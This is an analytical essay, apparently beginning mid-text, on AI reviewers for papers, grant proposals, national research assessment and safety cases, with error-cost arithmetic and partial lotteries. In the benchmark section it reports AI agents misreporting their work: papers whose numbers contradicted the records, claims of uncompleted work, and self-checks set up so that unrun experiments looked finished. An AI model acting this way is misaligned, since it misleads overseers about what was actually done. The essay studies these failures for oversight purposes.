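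To isolate the effect of style, Li and colleagues had a model rephrase parts of the human papers without changing their content. Papers that originally averaged 5.69 rose to 5.94 after the model polished 40% of the text. That 0.25-point increase is almost as large as the overall gap of 0.28 between AI-written and human papers. Some of it may be chance, because these papers started below the human average of 5.94 and low scores tend to rise on a second reading. However, chance wouldn't explain why scores rose further as the model polished more of the text.

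Rejected papers could also be revised based on the AI reviews and resubmitted. The AI reviewer had accepted every AI-written paper after two rounds of revision, while 5% of the human-written papers were still rejected after five. Human checkers found improvements on 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could fix. Some of the rise in scores could also come from the extra attempts, or from changes that raised the AI reviewer's scores without improving the papers.

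The human papers that kept failing were often about risks, bias, attacks or limitations. Human papers with more negative words in the abstract tended to get lower AI scores, while AI-written papers with more negative words tended to get higher ones. The analysis doesn't separate tone from topic or quality, so we can't conclude from it that negative wording lowers a score. If it does, an AI reviewer would be a poor choice for selecting safety research, much of which reports that something is dangerous or doesn't work. Editors could easily test this by having the AI reviewer score two versions of the same abstract, one presenting the finding as a problem and the other as progress.

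### AI-written papers on open research problems

*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark whose AI judges gave inconsistent overall grades, checks papers against specific conditions instead of asking the open-ended question of which is best. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions that each follow-up must meet to succeed. Nine AI agents attempted all 15 follow-ups, and GPT-6 Astra graded the resulting 135 papers, together with their code and records, against those conditions.

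None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' requirements. The automated judge failed 114 papers on integrity alone. In 85 papers the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Someone who ranked the papers and took the top tenth would have 13 papers, none of which met all the requirements. Selecting the top-ranked items therefore requires a separate check that they are good enough, because the best items in a ranking can still be poor.

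The scientists also tested the automated grading. Each original author received three of the AI-written follow-ups, in random order and without the agents' names, and wrote comments on them. The benchmark team split the comments into single judgements and compared them with the judge's verdicts:

| What the scientists were asked | Judgements | Covered by the written conditions | Judge agreed, where covered |
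|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it near the original paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

(The percentages are averages over papers.)

No paper in the benchmark met its scientist's full conditions, so a judge that failed every paper would also have reached perfect agreement on goals. The result is good evidence that the judge doesn't pass these failed papers, but almost no evidence that it would recognise a successful one.

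Agreement was lowest on quality and impact, which matter most when choosing among good papers. In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge was highly confident that the paper engaged substantively with earlier work, and cited its comparisons with several existing methods. The paper did make those comparisons, but they didn't explain why the new method took the form it did.

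GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers, which passed the integrity check in 11 of 15 cases, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, four for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for the other six agents. Astra may have been the most careful agent, but the scientists checked only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody has tested whether Astra grades its own papers too leniently.

AI agents may be unreliable judges of their own work in general. The team read the records of 64 attempts and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four methods in two settings but scheduled them in only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, but gave it the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 scheduled runs had finished, and the four missing experiments were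 never run.

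## What errors in the middle of a ranking cost

Someone who wants a few good ideas can ignore the ones just below the cut-off. A research funder that supports 30% of its applicants can't ignore them so easily, because its cut-off runs through the middle tier, where experts agree least. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) cites an analysis that placed about 45% of NeurIPS 2015 papers and 30% of NeurIPS 2016 papers in a "messy middle", where agreement between reviewers was close to random. An AI reviewer will probably make many mistakes in the middle tier too.

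### The loss from a wrong choice

A funder that picks the worse of two proposals loses the difference in value between them, not the full value of the better one. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that an AI reviewer's scores and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and that the reviewer has to choose between two proposals:

| Difference in quality (standard deviations) | Chance of choosing the worse proposal | Average loss (standard deviations) |
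|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.33 |

When two proposals are nearly equal, the reviewer is wrong almost half the time, but each mistake causes very little loss. The average loss is greatest when the proposals differ by about two standard deviations. Mistakes are less common there, but each causes 20 times as much loss as a mistake in the first row.

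Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 30. The 30 best proposals average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in quality. The 30 with the highest AI scores average half that, so the funder loses about 0.58 standard deviations of quality per funded proposal. About 14 of the 30 grants go to weaker proposals instead of ones among the best 30.

About half of these mistakes involve proposals within half a standard deviation of the true cut-off, but those mistakes cause only about a fifth of the loss. Most of the loss comes from good proposals that the reviewer badly underrated and weak ones that it badly overrated. A funder therefore gains more from catching these large errors than from putting the proposals around the cut-off in the right order.

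### When errors near the cut-off are expensive

This arithmetic assumes that value rises smoothly with quality. Suppose instead that one proposal is worth 100 units, the other 99 are worth 1 unit each, and the valuable one looks like the rest. A perfect judge would fund 30 proposals worth 129 units in total. A funder that can't recognise the valuable proposal has a 30% chance of supporting it, and gets about 60 units on average. The average loss is now more than half of the total, and almost all of it comes from the chance of missing the valuable proposal.

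These errors also matter more to applicants than to funders. If two proposals are almost equally good, the funder loses almost nothing by choosing the slightly worse one, but one team gets a grant and the other gets nothing. Cortes and Lawrence similarly warn against judging researchers by how many papers they have at leading conferences, especially early in a career, when there have been too few decisions for luck to average out.

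Errors don't average out over repeated applications if they always go against the same people. Suppose an AI reviewer marks down one small group of applicants by 0.3 standard deviations, although their proposals are as good as everyone else's. If 30% of other applicants succeed, only about 20.5% of this group will. The funder will hardly notice, because the proposals it supports instead are nearly as good. But if each applicant tries five times, with independent results, 32% of the group will never get a grant, compared with 17% of the others. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, warns that language-based systems may favour fluent, polished applications, which would put small organisations without professional help at a disadvantage.

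### What became of papers and grants near the cut-off

*Cortes and Lawrence* searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680 online, 427 of them in other journals or conferences. The most cited of these had more citations than all but two of the 414 accepted papers. The committee failed to recognise the value concentrated in this one paper, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

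The reviewers had some relevant information that their main scores didn't capture. They also said, yes or no, whether a paper might have a major impact, and rated their confidence in their reviews. Among accepted papers, the impact answers correlated with later citations at 0.16 and the confidence ratings at 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the main score. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use.

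Their citation figures cover all rejected papers, not just the borderline ones. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) looks more closely at papers that narrowly failed. Wang asked which of 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 a conference should add if it had a few more places. If the extra places amounted to 10% of the accepted papers, the rejected papers with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher on citations than a random draw from all rejected papers. With 1% more places, the advantage was 10.7 points.

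So reviewers' scores contain some information even about rejected papers, but not a lot, since 6.6 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The figures exclude the 30% of rejected papers for which Wang couldn't find citation records.

Wang mainly tested the golden ticket, a rule that lets one reviewer rescue a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used such a rule since 2017. Wang imitated it by choosing papers whose highest score was unusually far above the second highest, after adjusting for the average. On average, these papers were cited no more than randomly drawn ones. However, supporters of golden tickets hope to find rare breakthroughs, which could be valuable even if the average selected paper is not.

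Wang also summarises evidence from grants, which suggests that the exact position of the cut-off means little. In an Australian study, 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them. In the United States, a stimulus programme let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 projects that it would normally have rejected. A study found no statistically significant difference in citation impact per dollar between these projects and 458 above the cut-off, though this doesn't establish that the two groups were equally good.

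### Drawing lots for middling proposals

Some funders have responded with partial lotteries, which use expert scores for the clear cases and chance for the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation has used one since 2019. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, describe how it works:

1. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality from its scores, allowing for harsh and lenient reviewers. It also gives an interval of plausible values.
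2. If there is money for 100 grants, the estimate for the proposal ranked 100th becomes the provisional cut-off.
3. The foundation funds proposals whose whole interval lies above the cut-off and rejects those whose whole interval lies below it. It draws lots among the proposals whose interval contains the cut-off.

Goldberg and colleagues applied this procedure to 353 Swiss proposals from 2020. It funded 28.0% of them outright and put only 3.7%, or 13 proposals, into a draw in which each had a 54% chance of funding. When they built the intervals by letting missing scores take any possible value, 26.9% entered the draw. How many proposals count as middling therefore depends heavily on how the funder measures uncertainty.

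The British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand use a simpler design, in which every proposal above a minimum standard has the same chance. The table compares several designs for a funder that supports 30% of proposals, again with a correlation of 0.5 between scores and quality:

| How the funder chooses | Average quality of funded proposals (standard deviations above the mean) |
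|---|---|
| A perfect judge picks the best 30% | 1.16 |
| Top 30% by score | 0.58 |
| Top 20% by score, then a draw for half of the next 20% | 0.56 |
| A draw among the top 60% by score | 0.32 |
| A draw among all proposals | 0 |

A lottery limited to the middle tier loses almost none of the benefit of scoring, because scores are a poor guide to the order of proposals so close together. A lottery among the top 60% loses nearly half of that benefit. Lotteries may be particularly suitable when AI reviewers give many items the same score, since any other way of breaking the ties would also be arbitrary.

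### Objections to lotteries

Goldberg and colleagues prove a version of the objection that lotteries waste information. If a funder knows exactly how its scores relate to quality, a lottery can never raise the expected value of what it funds, because the expected value of a draw is an average over the possible selections, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. The Swiss foundation justifies its lottery with a statistical model of how scores relate to quality, so under its own assumptions it could do at least as well without a lottery.

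Goldberg and colleagues reply that funders don't really know how their scores go wrong. Suppose two proposals with overlapping intervals compete for one grant. A funder that always picks the one with the higher estimate might be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss picks the better one half the time, whichever that is. They designed a lottery called MERIT to do as well as possible in the worst case. In simulations with a known error model, MERIT did about as well as the Swiss lottery and selection by model-adjusted scores. In the worst case, it captured up to 19 percentage points more of the best proposals than the Swiss lottery.

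The worst-case argument seems weak for a funder that makes hundreds of grants, since its scores are unlikely to be wrong in the worst possible way every time. Saving time is a better reason to use a lottery, and several funders have given it. A panel that can leave close calls to chance doesn't have to spend hours arguing about them.

Another objection is that a lottery only moves the arbitrary decision to the edge of the draw. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) shows that, on data from ICLR and NeurIPS, changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under existing lottery designs, because the paper moved into or out of the draw.

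Their remedy is to let the chance of funding rise gradually with the score. Suppose four proposals have average scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and there is money for two. The rule doubles each score, subtracts 0.6, and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The chances are then 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, which add up to two. If the second proposal's score rises by 0.05, the number to subtract becomes 0.65 to keep the total at two. The second proposal's chance rises to 0.25 and the third's falls to 0.75. A tiny change in either proposal's score can't move it from certain rejection to a good chance of funding.

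The surveys that Wang cites suggest that researchers don't consider lotteries unfair. Applicants to the New Zealand scheme preferred randomisation by about two to one, and scientists elsewhere accepted a draw if peer review had screened the proposals first. Lotteries might also help groups that reviewers tend to underrate. The British Academy extended its trial after the diversity of both applicants and award holders increased, though the increase could partly be because a lottery attracts different applicants.

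### Using AI to discard weak proposals

Lotteries save work near the cut-off, but someone still has to review every proposal first, which is becoming harder as applications increase. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, is opening up data on as many as 2,000 proposals to test whether AI could reduce the burden.

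The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, already uses AI to help discard weak biomedical research proposals before peer review (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas et al., 2024, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*). Three small language models, trained on earlier proposals and their review scores, each sort a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. If all three choose the bottom class, two experienced evaluators look at the proposal, and it still goes to peer review if either has a reasonable doubt about discarding it.

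The foundation first ran the system in 2022 alongside its normal process, so it could see how the flagged proposals would have fared:

| | Proposals | Flagged by AI | Reinstated by people | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

(The 2025 figures come from a summary of Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.)

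In the 2022 trial, one proposal that the models flagged and both evaluators agreed to discard won a grant in the normal process. The programme funds roughly 5% of applicants, so 86 proposals chosen at random would have included about four winners. The screening was probably better than chance, but one mistake in one year is too little evidence to estimate its error rate.

The human check has been of limited use. Evaluators reinstated 65 proposals in 2022 and 2023, but none of them won a grant. In the trial, the foundation also mixed in 13 proposals that the AI had not flagged, and the evaluators wanted to discard one that later won. Both of these winners were very different from projects that usually succeed in the programme. This is worrying if the most valuable research tends to be unusual, because a model trained on past scores and an evaluator who knows what usually wins may overlook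 the same proposals.

Nobody can count the good proposals the system wrongly discards once it is in real use, because discarded proposals never reach peer review. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues also expect later versions of the models to learn from discarded proposals as examples of weak work, which could reinforce a mistake. Sending a random sample of flagged proposals to full review would measure the error rate and improve the training data.

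The savings are modest as well. Selection costs about 3% of the programme's funding, or roughly €750,000 on a budget of €25 million. Discarding 63 of 493 proposals would save at most 13% of that, just under €100,000. If the foundation discards a proposal that would have won, the grant, which can be worth €500,000 or more, goes to another project. The foundation then loses only the difference in value between the two projects, which may be small or very large.

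Some evaluators suggested that a lottery after the first screening would be cheaper and fairer. The foundation declined because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature. It also ruled out a lottery after peer review because its interviews often change the ranking. The first reason is good, since the earlier table shows how much quality can be lost in a draw among many unequal proposals. The second holds only if the interviews improve the ranking, and the reported size of the changes doesn't show that they do.

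A stricter AI screen can do much more damage. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues tested two screening methods on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. A committee had sent 323 of these to expert review. A language model would have excluded 175 of the 323 (54%), while a simple search for expert-chosen keywords would have excluded 68.

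The language model kept fewer proposals, which explains some of the difference. But 61% of the proposals it kept were ones the committee wanted, compared with 69% for the keywords, so lowering its cut-off might not have been enough. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't claim that every language model would do this badly. Their broader point is that reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that gets through the screen, but can't recover a good one that it excludes.

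Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports a more favourable result. On more than 200 past applications, AI was about as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the projects that the organisation had funded, though its shortlist would have differed somewhat. The organisation suggests that the AI may have detected something its reviewers missed, but the different choices could just as well be mistakes, since rejected projects have no results to compare.

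### Scoring a whole country's research

Individual errors matter less when only the average counts. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades research from every university, and its results influence how much public money each one receives. According to Thelwall, who worked on the AI trial for the REF, 1,120 experts examined 185,594 outputs from 157 institutions in the 2021 exercise, or about 166 per expert even if only one person read each output.

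The UK's four higher education funding bodies commissioned a test of whether AI could take over some of this work. The system learned to predict journal articles' scores from patterns in the scores people had given. Nature reported in December 2022 that the system matched the human score up to 72% of the time, and that its scores correlated very highly with human scores when averaged by institution. The researchers still considered it too inaccurate to assist the assessors and recommended a larger pilot. According to Times Higher Education's *REF robot reviewers ‘not yet ready’ to replace human judgement* (2022), they also concluded that automation should support rather than replace peer review.

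These results are compatible. Suppose the AI scores 28% of articles one level too high or too low, with equal probability. The error on a single article then has a standard deviation of about 0.53 levels. This falls to 0.05 for the average of 100 articles, but only to 0.26 for the average of a department with four. If all the errors were in the same direction, the average would be off by 0.28 levels however many articles there were. A university could therefore accept frequent random errors on its papers, but not a model that consistently underrates one of its fields.

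Most academics oppose using AI to assess work in REF 2029, the UK's next research assessment exercise, and humanities scholars are especially opposed, according to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025).

### Why a safety case needs a different rule

When judging safety cases, accepting an unsafe system causes harm, and rejecting a safe one causes delay and lost benefits. Safety cases don't compete for a fixed budget, so the loss from a mistake is not the difference between two candidates.

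Let A be the cost of a false accept, R the cost of a false reject, and p the probability that the system is safe. Accepting the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is better only if (1 − p) × A is smaller than p × R, which means

p > A / (A + R)

If a false accept is 99 times as bad as a false reject (A = 99 and R = 1), the case should pass only if the probability of safety is above 0.99.

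Suppose that 90% of the cases a regulator receives are safe, and that an AI reviewer approves 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 cases, it approves 81 safe ones and 3 unsafe ones, so an approved case has about a 96% chance (81/84) of being safe. A 96% chance of being good would be excellent in a ranking of research proposals, but it is not enough here, because accepting the case has an expected loss of about 3.5, compared with about 1 for rejecting it.

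More approvals help only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Three independent approvals raise the probability to 0.996, which is enough. Three approvals from reviewers with identical errors leave it at 0.964. The table shows what several rules would cost over 100 cases, of which 90 are safe:

| Rule for accepting a case | Safe cases rejected | Unsafe cases accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
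| Accept every case | 0 | 10 | 990 |
| One reviewer approves | 9 | 3 | 306 |
| Three reviewers with identical errors approve | 9 | 3 | 306 |
| At least two of three independent reviewers approve | 2.5 | 2.2 | 216 |
| Reject every case | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| All three independent reviewers approve | 24.4 | 0.27 | 51 |

With these invented costs, relying on a single AI reviewer is worse than rejecting everything. A majority vote is also worse than rejecting everything, because a system is only 92% likely to be safe when two reviewers approve and one objects. Requiring all three to approve is the best of these rules, even though it rejects more than a quarter of the safe systems.

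AI reviewers are unlikely to be completely independent, since those from different companies often raise the same criticisms. If one unsafe case in ten has a flaw that every available reviewer overlooks, their approvals together can multiply the odds of safety by at most ten, the same limit as for the ten papers that relied on one theory. That would raise a probability of 0.90 to at most 0.989, so no number of approvals from these reviewers would reach 0.99.

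A lottery doesn't help with borderline safety cases either. Funders can draw lots because they have to fund a fixed number of proposals and the ones in the draw are about equally good, but a regulator doesn't have to accept any safety case. For a case with a 0.964 probability of safety, deciding by coin toss has an expected loss of about 2.3, more than twice the loss from rejecting the case until the developer provides better evidence.
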